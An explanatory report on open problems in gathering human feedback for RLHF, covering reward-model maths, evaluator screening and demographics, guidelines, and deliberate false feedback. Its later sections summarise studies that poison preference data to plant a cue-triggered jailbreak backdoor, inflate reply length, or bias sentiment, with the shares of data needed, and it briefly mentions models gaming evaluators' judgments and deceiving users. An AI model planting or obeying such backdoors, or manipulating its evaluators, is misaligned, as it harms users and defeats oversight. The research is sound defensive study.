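# Open problems in collecting human feedback for reinforcement learning from human feedback

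## How human feedback is collected and turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. A company that wants a chatbot to give helpful, tactful and truthful replies cannot write those qualities down as a formula for a computer to maximise, but it can pay people to read two replies and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, and the company then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The people who judge the replies are called evaluators in this report, and annotators, labellers or raters elsewhere.

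*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from human feedback to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. Christiano and colleagues popularised the present procedure in 2017, and by 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used it to finish training their chatbots. The survey sorts most of the procedure's problems by the step at which they arise: collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the chatbot. Problems in collecting feedback have the widest effects because the later steps rely entirely on the evaluators' recorded answers, with no independent check on whether a reply was good.

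### One comparison, from the screen to the reward model

A real dataset contains thousands of comparisons like the one in *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF, which shows two commercial chatbots' responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Lambert is an AI researcher who commissioned human data while at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Poem A is four rhyming couplets in which the fish finds the ocean growing in her heart. Poem B rhymes only occasionally, plays on the three-second memory that goldfish supposedly have, and ends on a line without a verb. Neither poem is right or wrong, and no program can check them, so a person has to say which is better.

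An evaluator comparing this pair in the interface Anthropic built for its early Claude models would converse with the model, receive the two poems as replies, and mark a preference on an eight-step scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. Training then uses only which poem the evaluator preferred, not how strongly. The reward model receives the request, the chosen poem and the rejected poem. "Chosen" means only that the evaluator judged the poem better than the other, so both may be bad or both excellent.

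Lambert's two poems are a good teaching example but would be rather poor training data, because they come from rival companies' chatbots. Both replies in a training comparison should come from the model being trained or a close relative of it, since models phrase things differently and the reward model has to score the trained model's phrasing accurately. Practitioners call judgments of such replies on-policy data. The "policy" is the AI model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing outputs.

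The reward model takes in the request and one poem and gives back a single number, the reward. To turn two rewards into a prediction about the evaluator, the usual choice is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) is the reward for poem A, and d is the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, the formula gives a 50% chance that the evaluator will pick A. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises this to 73%, since 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so rewards of 1.4 and 0.4 give the same prediction as rewards of 101.4 and 100.4. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same request.

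Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that it assigns high probability to the choices evaluators made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the evaluator's choice. If the model scores response A 2 points above response B, it assigns A a probability of 0.88 and B a probability of 0.12. The penalty is then 0.13 if the evaluator picks A and 2.13 if the evaluator picks B. The size of the correction to the score gap equals the probability of the response the evaluator did not pick, so it is about seven times as large when the evaluator picks B.

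Suppose a hundred evaluators compare the pair and 88 pick A. Each vote for A widens the gap slightly, and each vote for B narrows it by more. At a gap of 2, the 88 small effects and the 12 large ones cancel, so the gap stays there. The fitted gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote was. It is the same whether the twelve dissenters had different taste, misread the poem, or clicked at random to finish the batch. When each pair has only one vote, the same balancing happens across pairs that the reward model treats as alike.

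In the last step, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Evaluators take no part in this step. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text without one. Evaluators then compare the updated chatbot's replies, and the cycle repeats.

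### Two formal models of feedback

The usual mathematical account of the collection step is very short. Casper and colleagues write it, with slight simplification of the notation, as:

x ~ π

y = f(H, x, ε)

The policy π produces an example x, such as the pair of poems. A human H, whose preferences are assumed to fit some reward function, looks at x and gives feedback y, which is a function f of H, x and random noise ε. The Bradley–Terry model is one choice of f. It assumes the evaluator perceives the true value of A's reward minus B's, adds a random error from the logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), and picks A if the total is above zero. That error has to account for everything that makes evaluators answer differently from one another, or from how they themselves answered an hour earlier.

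As a description of a paid workforce this leaves a good deal out. In an appendix the survey offers a fuller version:

H_sample, H_feedback ~ ΔH

x ~ s(π, H_sample, c_sample)

y = f(v(π, x), H_feedback, c_feedback)

Each added term stands for something that happens in practice.

| Term | What it is | The complication behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ΔH | A distribution of people, or of groups who judge together, in place of one human | Evaluators differ in background, taste and skill, and a few may be hostile |
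| H_sample and H_feedback | The person who draws out the example, and the person who judges it | Someone writes the prompts and can steer the conversation, or plant material in it |
| c_sample and c_feedback | The circumstances in which each of them works | Haste, fatigue and the wording of instructions change answers, and preferences shift over time |
| s | The procedure that selects examples, which may bypass the policy altogether | The selection can be skewed, or unlike what users will later ask |
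| v | The rendering function: what the evaluator sees | The screen may hide what matters, as a flat picture hides depth, or may add tools for inspecting the model |

Whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the reply is an open question. Lambert, in his textbook, credits the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman with raising it. If one person does both, the model may earn approval by agreeing with views that the person has just expressed. Splitting the jobs is harder in a conversation of several turns, because someone must be on hand to choose a reply before it can continue.

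The fuller version has no noise term ε. It attributes what the simple account treats as chance to particular people in particular circumstances, where someone could in principle measure it and act on it. But the equations only name these influences. They give no form for f that could be fitted to data, and the paper presents them as a pointer to future work. They also have no separate term for whether the evaluator is able to judge x, or for a policy that has learned over rounds of training which errors evaluators make. Both problems are left implicit in f.

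### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues label each problem in their survey as either tractable or fundamental. A problem is tractable if better methodology could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Developers should respond to fundamental problems by either avoiding RLHF or compensating with other safety measures. The survey classifies ten problems with human feedback this way, and a second appendix gives a line or two of reasoning for each.

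| Problem | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them is difficult | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Some evaluators hold harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| An individual evaluator can poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| People make simple mistakes for want of time, attention or care | Tractable (marginal) | Better working conditions and quality checks |
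| Evaluators see only part of what matters | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the policy observes |
| People cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human cognitive capacity is limited |
| People can be misled, so a model can game their judgments | Fundamental | Human fallibility persists, above all under pressure from a policy in training |
| The way examples are gathered can introduce harmful biases | Tractable | Better curation |
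| Quality trades off against cost | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
| Richness of feedback trades off against efficiency | Fundamental | Richer answers take more effort |

The survey lists two further problems under the reward model, although they begin with the evaluators. A reward function captures one person's values poorly, and a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. The survey classes both problems as fundamental and describes the second as a limit of AI alignment in general rather than of RLHF in particular.

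They also call the line between the classes soft, and the table is consistent with that. They class careless mistakes as tractable, though nobody can eliminate them, and the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental, though money eases it. The word "fundamental" seems to have two meanings here. For difficult tasks, it means that past some point no amount of selection, training or pay will let a person judge the work. For the trade-off, it means only that better data takes more effort, which is true of nearly any way of getting information out of people. Replacing RLHF with another method that relies on people would therefore not remove the trade-off.

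Later evidence could show that a ceiling is higher than it looked, for instance if evaluators can judge harder work once they have help, although it would be debatable whether the assisted procedure is still RLHF. A trade-off will remain, and experiments can only show how steep it is. For the tractable problems, the reasons in the table are forecasts about remedies, which the appendix names without showing that they work. On one of them, the choice of instructions for evaluators, the survey reported in 2023 that there was no public research into the effects. For partial views, it says that presenting everything the policy observes in a form people can follow "may be challenging", and that difficulty could turn out to be most of the problem.

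### How a collection contract runs

Much of what the symbol H stands for depends on how a laboratory buys feedback. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the process. A laboratory either hires its own evaluators or, more often for a large job, uses a vendor such as Scale AI that recruits and manages them. Vendors can organise only so many people at once and tend to favour clients with big budgets and well-known names, so a new entrant may have trouble getting data quickly. Laboratories have to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead.

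The buyer and vendor then agree on intricate written instructions, with many priorities and corner cases. Outsiders normally don't see these, but OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. They were later deleted, and Lambert hosts a copy he recovered.

The data arrives in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks. In the early weeks, the buyer reviews the evaluators' work, narrows the goals, adjusts the method and discards a larger share of the data than in later weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

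This timing is awkward because the data should be on-policy, meaning that evaluators should compare outputs from a recent version of the model. The laboratory therefore needs its training and testing systems working before the first batch arrives. A team doing this for the first time may see no improvement by the final weeks and still have to collect comparisons of outputs from a model it has little confidence in. Experienced teams repeat the whole process; Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

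Ordinary users also provide feedback. A chatbot may show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or offer two replies and ask which is better. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT showed him, with content so similar that choosing between them could provide little information. Whether a company trains on this feedback or only uses it to compare models varies by product.

This is one practitioner's account, and there is little to check it against. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Vendors' default terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data they buy. Outside researchers therefore have to study feedback quality on the few public datasets, or on small ones made for the purpose, and argue by analogy to the data that laboratories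 use.

### What human preference data is still used for

In 2022 people were the only reliable source of preference judgments. By 2026 other signals had replaced much of this human judgment. One is AI feedback, in which a model judges in place of a person, at a small fraction of the price. Another is a reward that a program computes by checking the answer, for example against a known solution. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), these automatically checked rewards are used mostly in mathematics and coding. For open-ended tasks, the paper describes a newer method that uses a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A language model assesses each criterion and the results are combined into a single score, so the quality of the score depends on the quality of that model.

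None of these signals can be used to decide which goldfish poem is better, or which of two explanations has the kinder tone. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and this remains the most distinctive use of human judgments. But AI models now make such judgments too. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert calls AI feedback the default and says that in academic work it performs about as well as human preference data. He reports that the leading laboratories still use human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage. He says this advantage may come more from the range of prompts people bring, or from the implicit feedback in their behaviour, than from the labels themselves.

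The laboratories do not publish how much of their feedback comes from people and how much from language models, so the firmest evidence comes from developers who document their training. Lambert cites NVIDIA, whose technical reports describe using a mix of human preferences from Scale AI and judgments by language models for several Nemotron models. He also cites research in which the best results came from sending a set of challenging items to people and most of the rest to a model. Developers also still need people for benchmarks and for the ground truth used to check model judges. Some have suggested that human data gives finer control over a product's behaviour or a chatbot's personality, but Lambert knows of no study that tests this. If the large laboratories divide the work by difficulty in this way, the comparisons that reach a human evaluator in 2026 are harder on average than those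 of 2022, because models judge most of the easier ones.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb for dividing work between humans and AI: human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. But his own chapter on preference data lists biases in human judgments that carry over into the trained model, including preferences for flattery, length and whatever comes at the start of a reply. At most, human data is less biased than a model judge's feedback, and the size of the difference will depend on the task.

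Some newer methods also use human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) studies long research reports, which have no answer key. General rubrics written by people predicted which report readers would prefer about as accurately as guessing. The researchers instead trained a model to write a separate rubric for each query, and rewarded it when the rubric agreed with recorded human preferences. With that reward alone, accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 65%, a modest result when guessing gives 50%. Adding rewards for format and for quality as judged by a language model gave the best accuracy, but human preferences remained the main signal. In this design, an evaluator's error can enter the rubrics, and a model judge will then apply it to reports the evaluator never saw.

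## Selecting and instructing the evaluators

Careful, honest evaluators can still push a model in a direction its users would not want. This can happen when the evaluators differ from the users, or when the written guidelines set priorities those users would reject. Ordinary quality checks can miss both problems because they compare evaluators with one another or with the researchers, and both groups may share the same biases.

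### How OpenAI screened its evaluators

The best-documented case is InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates took a four-part test. In the first two parts, they flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and ranked model outputs by quality. The researchers measured how often the candidates' answers matched their own. In the third part, candidates replied to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. In the fourth, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 on the written replies, and made the final choice by judgment.

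Screening candidates by how often they agree with the researchers is partly sensible, since a candidate who cannot tell that a summary has left out the main point should fail. But both mistakes and differences of opinion lower the agreement rate. Suppose a test has 100 items, of which 80 are simple matters of quality and 20 depend on values, such as whether a joke about religion is offensive. One group of candidates matches the researchers on 80% of both kinds. A second group does equally well on the simple items but holds different values and matches on only 30% of the others, which gives it an expected score of 70. With a hard cutoff at 75, about 91% of the first group would pass and about 14% of the second. If the groups applied in equal numbers, the first would make up about 87% of those hired, even though both groups judged quality equally well.

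The example is hypothetical, and a soft cutoff would weaken the effect, but it shows how a ten-point difference in average agreement can produce a very lopsided workforce. Casper and colleagues criticised OpenAI's procedure because of this selection effect. The procedure was not unusual. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of RLHF, lists agreement with experts and agreement among evaluators as the two standard screening criteria.

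As a partial check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors, gave it no screening test and kept its judgments out of the training data. These evaluators preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. In another test, reward models predicted evaluators' choices with 72.4% accuracy when those evaluators had contributed training data and 69.6% when they had not.

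These results are evidence against the worry that InstructGPT had learned the quirks of a few individuals. They are weaker evidence about values, because evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The choice was therefore usually easy, and people with quite different values could have made it the same way. The unscreened group also came from the same two labour markets.

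### Who the evaluators were

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT evaluators a voluntary survey, and 19 replied. Just over half identified as Southeast Asian and just under a third as White. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Filipinos and Bangladeshis together made up 44% of respondents, or about eight people, though Casper and colleagues describe them as roughly half the pool. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the evaluators OpenAI used two years earlier were more likely to be White and American.

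*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's main account from the same period, describes a group of about 30 "select" workers, half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Casper and colleagues report that 68% of the evaluators were White, drawn from an initial population that was 82% White. The roughly 15 Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because they were paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations.

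*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) similarly reports that when Anthropic paid roughly 300 people to provoke harmful outputs from its models, about 50 of them carried out some 80% of the attacks. When a few workers produce most of the labels a reward model learns from, a table of worker demographics can badly misrepresent who supplied them. Google acknowledged in *LaMDA* (2022) that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its evaluators and that the pool might not reflect its users.

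These figures describe small groups who worked on models that their developers have long since replaced. OpenAI published less about its evaluators after InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, found no further information about evaluators for GPT-4 and later work.

### Whether a different pool produces a different model

The PRISM dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that people's preferences about AI replies are subjective and depend on context. Even when a dataset like this shows that people want different things, a reward model trained on it might average those differences away.

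Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested this by training models on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the prompts concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety training, so participants saw a lot of objectionable text. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small open models on feedback from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each group being compared. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference data without fitting a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained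 models' replies.

| Groups | Difference in ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's | Toxicity was 0.035 lower with women's feedback |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives' odds of giving a higher emotional-awareness rating were 1.27 times liberals' | Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' feedback |
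| White and Black participants | Black participants' odds of giving a higher emotional-awareness rating were 1.44 times White participants' | Emotional awareness was 0.046 higher with White participants' feedback |

Ali and colleagues describe the first difference by saying that men found replies "18% less toxic", but 0.82 is an odds ratio. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a reply toxic, an otherwise similar man would have a 45% chance. The odds ratio of 1.44 would raise a 50% chance to 59%.

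All the trained models' scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's. The choice of evaluators mattered more for emotional awareness. Training on everyone's ratings of that quality raised the score by only 0.083, and the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' feedback differed by more than half that amount.

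Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but their feedback produced models that scored lower on it. This can happen because DPO learns from which reply a group rated higher, and rating every reply generously doesn't change that order. The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies, but its scores reflect some notion of emotional awareness, and a model will score better if the people whose feedback trained it shared that notion. The experiment is good evidence that different evaluators produce different models, but it gives no reason to think that liberals or White people understand emotions better.

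Contentious prompts about gender probably produce larger group differences than a request to summarise an email would. The groups were also modest in size, with the 138 Black participants able to supply at most 690 ratings for each quality. The analysis of ratings involved 70 tests, one for each pairing of 14 demographic categories with five qualities. Seven passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce three or four. The results for Black participants are among the strongest, while the result for conservatives on emotional awareness is less secure (p = 0.01). Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings, so the number of countries in a pool can be a poor measure of how varied its judgments are, at least when those countries are rich and Western.

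### What the instructions decide

Developers use guidelines to settle conflicts between values before evaluators see a reply. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT evaluators to consider whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless. It told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation of the models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that these were what they really cared about.

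Under the published guideline for the final evaluation, evaluators should normally prefer the more truthful and harmless output. They should prefer the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or lending. If two outputs are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, the one more likely to harm the end user ranks lower. In borderline cases, evaluators should ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

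A user might ask whether two common medicines are safe to take together. One reply gives a full answer with a small error about the dose, and the other says little beyond advising a call to a pharmacist. An evaluator following the training rule would have good reason to choose the first. Under the final rule, the same evaluator should choose the second because the question is medical. Both choices are correct under their respective rules, but they would train the reward model toward opposite preferences.

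Some of InstructGPT's behaviour is consistent with the instructions its evaluators were given. When a prompt told it to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, which is roughly what one would expect from training that prioritised helpfulness to the user. InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because evaluators were told to reward epistemic humility, or openness about uncertainty. If they are right, the evaluators followed a reasonable instruction and the model learned an exaggerated version of it.

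Those observations cover one model, with no comparison model trained on judgments made under other instructions. A proper experiment would randomly assign evaluators to two guidelines, show them the same outputs, and train a model on each set of judgments. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of instructions. Ali and colleagues gave every participant the same definitions, so their study can't show the effect of changing them. Instructions therefore very plausibly influence a trained model, but the size of the effect is unknown.

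Evaluators also receive guidance beyond the written guideline. OpenAI's researchers settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and they revised the instructions as the project went on, so labels from different months may follow different rules. Elsewhere, evaluators may get too little guidance to label consistently. In a survey of 160 US data workers for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

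### The political shift after RLHF

Casper and colleagues report that ChatGPT models became systematically more politically biased after RLHF, citing 2023 papers by Santurkar and colleagues and by Hartmann and colleagues. They suggest that the screening of evaluators may have contributed, but say the exact cause is unclear. The increase in bias does not by itself establish that the models adopted their evaluators' politics.

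Comparing a model before and after training cannot establish that evaluators changed its opinions, because other parts of the training procedure could also have changed them. Evaluators judged outputs and wrote example replies for the model to imitate, while researchers wrote the guidelines. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the InstructGPT reward model, and OpenAI had drawn many of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Any of these could shift a model's opinions. So could the reward model, if it learned to favour a tone or style more common in writing from one political side.

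Very little is known about the evaluators' politics. OpenAI's survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but its published results include no question about political views. It would be hard to infer a person's views on American issues just from knowing that they are a young graduate in Dhaka or Manila. Evaluators also had few chances to judge political opinions directly, since only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinionated content of any kind.

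Ali and colleagues showed that liberal and conservative feedback can produce measurably different models, which makes an evaluator effect more believable. But the effects were limited to the quality that people had rated. Feedback on emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity, and feedback on toxicity did not change emotional awareness. If evaluators' politics influenced ChatGPT mainly through judgments of non-political replies, the influence would have had to spread further than it did in that study. However, Ali and colleagues used small models and did not measure the models' political opinions. Training the same model on the same prompts with feedback from politically different groups of evaluators, then surveying the resulting models' opinions, would come much closer to an answer.

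### Quotas, panels and published guidelines

Casper and colleagues class choosing representative evaluators as a tractable problem, and recruiting a wider range of people is fairly easy. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total, or roughly 22 cents a rating. It is harder to decide whom the pool should represent and to make sure that their views reach the model.

Quotas would be the most direct remedy, but OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. Quotas would have to cover both people and labels, because a few fast workers could otherwise produce a disproportionate share of the labels. A team of 40 is too small for fine divisions, since two genders, five age bands and five ethnic groups already make 50 combinations. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small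 so they could talk to its members often, which would be harder with a larger team.

One member of a group cannot represent the rest. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and found values from 0.33 to 0.44. A quota guarantees that some conservatives or some women take part, but their views may be far from typical of their group.

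A large panel deals better with variation within groups, but it can still be unbalanced. Ali and colleagues aimed for political balance, yet 54% of their participants were on the liberal side and 19% on the conservative side. Only 4% were over 60. Developers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but then a few people represent millions. Developers must also choose a target population, which could be the model's present users, a national public, or everyone the model might affect. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority, that group's judgments should perhaps count for more. A panel that mirrors the whole population would not give them that extra weight. No sampling method can settle the choice of target population, so I consider this problem only partly tractable.

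A varied panel may also make little difference if training keeps only one winning reply per prompt. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups to mark replies as acceptable or unacceptable, with three people judging three replies to each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two replies won majority approval. This is weaker evidence of cultural difference than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting that share at random would have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-approved replies. But a single-winner rule would still discard replies that most evaluators accepted.

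Publishing guidelines is cheaper than either remedy and would let outsiders dispute a ranking of values before it shapes a product. OpenAI's rule for the final evaluation is public, so anyone can object to its exception for much more helpful answers. Publication would be more useful if it included the rules for training data, their revisions and the rulings on edge cases, because someone who read only the final evaluation rule would get the order of priorities in InstructGPT's training backwards.

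## Evaluators who give false feedback on purpose

Screening and clear instructions improve feedback only if evaluators report what they think. An evaluator who wants the model to misbehave may deliberately choose the worse output. Researchers call this sabotage data poisoning, which means deliberately adding false or harmful examples or labels to training data. Other evaluators may want a good model but overstate their opinions to make them count for more. Evaluators sabotage a model out of ill will or because someone pays them to, but anyone who cares about the result and has guessed how the developer combines the answers might exaggerate.

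### Why open-ended collection is exposed

Casper and colleagues point out that Anthropic let its early evaluators talk with the model about anything they liked. Each evaluator also judged the model's replies, and so decided both which situations entered the data and which behaviour counted as right in them. A malicious evaluator can therefore create a situation that no honest evaluator would think of, and reward bad behaviour in it.

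On ordinary requests, many honest ratings outweigh a few false ones. But if a saboteur is the only evaluator to rate the model's responses in some situation, no honest ratings counteract the false ones. The result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Searching the data for harmful requests would not expose it, because safety training deliberately includes such requests to teach the model to refuse them.

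However, the saboteur cannot write the replies or directly influence how they are scored during reinforcement learning. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) therefore expected RLHF to be harder to poison than training in which a model imitates example replies. Earlier researchers had poisoned that kind of training with about 100 examples.

### Three simulated attacks

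Rando and Tramèr altered part of Anthropic's public harmlessness data to simulate an evaluator who writes prompts, judges the replies, and wants a safety-trained model to obey harmful requests when a cue is present. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has no control over prompts and can only reverse labels, but sees the whole dataset and picks which labels to reverse. The aim is to make the model give longer replies, which cost more when a provider charges by length. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds comparisons, including the replies, to a public dataset that developers download. This attacker wants the model to praise or disparage a chosen company or group.

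| Study | Corrupted share | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% to 10% of comparisons | At 0.5% (212 comparisons), accuracy at picking the safer reply fell from 75% to 44% when the cue was present | The backdoor appeared at about 5% (some 2,100 comparisons) |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% of labels | The longer reply scored higher in 50% of test pairs, up from 42% | Replies were longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts |
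| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% of one dataset (3,500 comparisons) and 4.6% of another (2,000) | The attacker's replies outscored honestly preferred ones in 80–95% of pairs, up from 14–67% | The attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment |

A corrupted reward model does not always produce a corrupted policy. Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as much false data to change the policy as to make the reward model unreliable, although 3% was enough when they trained for longer or attacked only one topic. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model sometimes writes. Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the attacker's replies among the examples their model first learned to imitate. When they rescored the poisoned model's outputs with a clean reward model, it rarely picked the attacker's replies until those replies made up most of the outputs.

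Standard tests would have missed the damage to the reward models. Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model scored 74.4% on ordinary comparisons with 5% of its data poisoned, compared with 73.1% without poisoning. The reward models in *Best-of-Venom* were also as accurate on clean data as they were without poisoning.

*RLHFPoison* reports a figure of 73% for its attack, but reversing randomly chosen labels that favoured shorter replies already gave 57%, so the effect is smaller than it first appears. The average reply grew from 63 to 86 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The attack also requires seeing the whole dataset, which an ordinary evaluator can't do, so this attacker looks more like a rogue employee at the laboratory or its vendor.

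A small group of productive workers can make it practical for an attacker to falsify 5% of the comparisons, a share that Rando and Tramèr thought was probably impractical. The Mechanical Turk workers in Anthropic's select group each supplied, on average, slightly more than 5% of its comparisons, so one of them could have reached that share alone by falsifying everything they submitted.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers trained models of at most 13 billion parameters and edited existing datasets rather than collecting new feedback. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer checked no labels and reused the evaluators' prompts in reinforcement learning. Newer models and stricter collection could raise or lower the thresholds.

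### Sabotage through ordinary users' votes

Nobody screens a chatbot's users, who both write the prompts and judge the replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) noted increasing interest in training on users' feedback, such as thumbs-up votes, alongside feedback from paid evaluators. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user could lastingly change the knowledge and behaviour of a model trained on such votes, for everyone who used it. The attacker needed only to send prompts and vote on the replies.

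A later version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the attacker could add new factual claims, both fictional and about the real world. This makes the 5% threshold less reassuring, because an attacker with a small share of all votes could cast every vote on an obscure subject, and a false claim about it might go unopposed.

The attack is therefore practical against a model whose developer trains on users' votes without effective checks. A commercial chatbot's exposure depends on whether the company trains on votes, how it filters them and how many other people vote on the same subject. Companies publish little about this. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using known differences in performance between models to filter and weight votes from unvetted users. That could catch careless voters, but a saboteur could get a high weight by voting honestly on everything except the target.

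### How exaggeration pays

Suppose five evaluators say how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the mean. Four want 4 and one wants 6, so the mean of their honest answers is 4.4. If the fifth evaluator reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.2, which is closer to the 6 that this person wants. If the developer uses the median, the middle answer when all five are in order, the result is 4 whether the fifth evaluator reports 6 or 10, so this person gains nothing by exaggerating.

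A drawback of the median is that the fifth evaluator's honest wish also has no effect. If the right target is the mean of the true wishes, the median misses it by 0.4. But if the aim is to minimise the total distance between the result and what people want, the median is better even when everyone is honest, with a total distance of 2 compared with 3.2 for the mean.

Evaluators who compare replies have no score to inflate, but they can still exaggerate by misreporting their order of preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that RLHF can implicitly combine conflicting preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule in which a reply earns one point each time a voter places it above another reply. Suppose three evaluators rank three replies A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone answers honestly, A wins with 8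 points to B's 7. If the two who favour B falsely claim to prefer C to A, B wins with 7 points, because A drops to 6 and C gets only 2.

### What strategyproof rules cost

A method for learning from feedback is strategyproof if no evaluator can get a result they like better by lying, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

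In one of their examples, the first of two evaluators cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on each quality, while reply B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. With honest feedback, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first evaluator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first evaluator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. In the worst case, one such evaluator among many can make the result of one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad.

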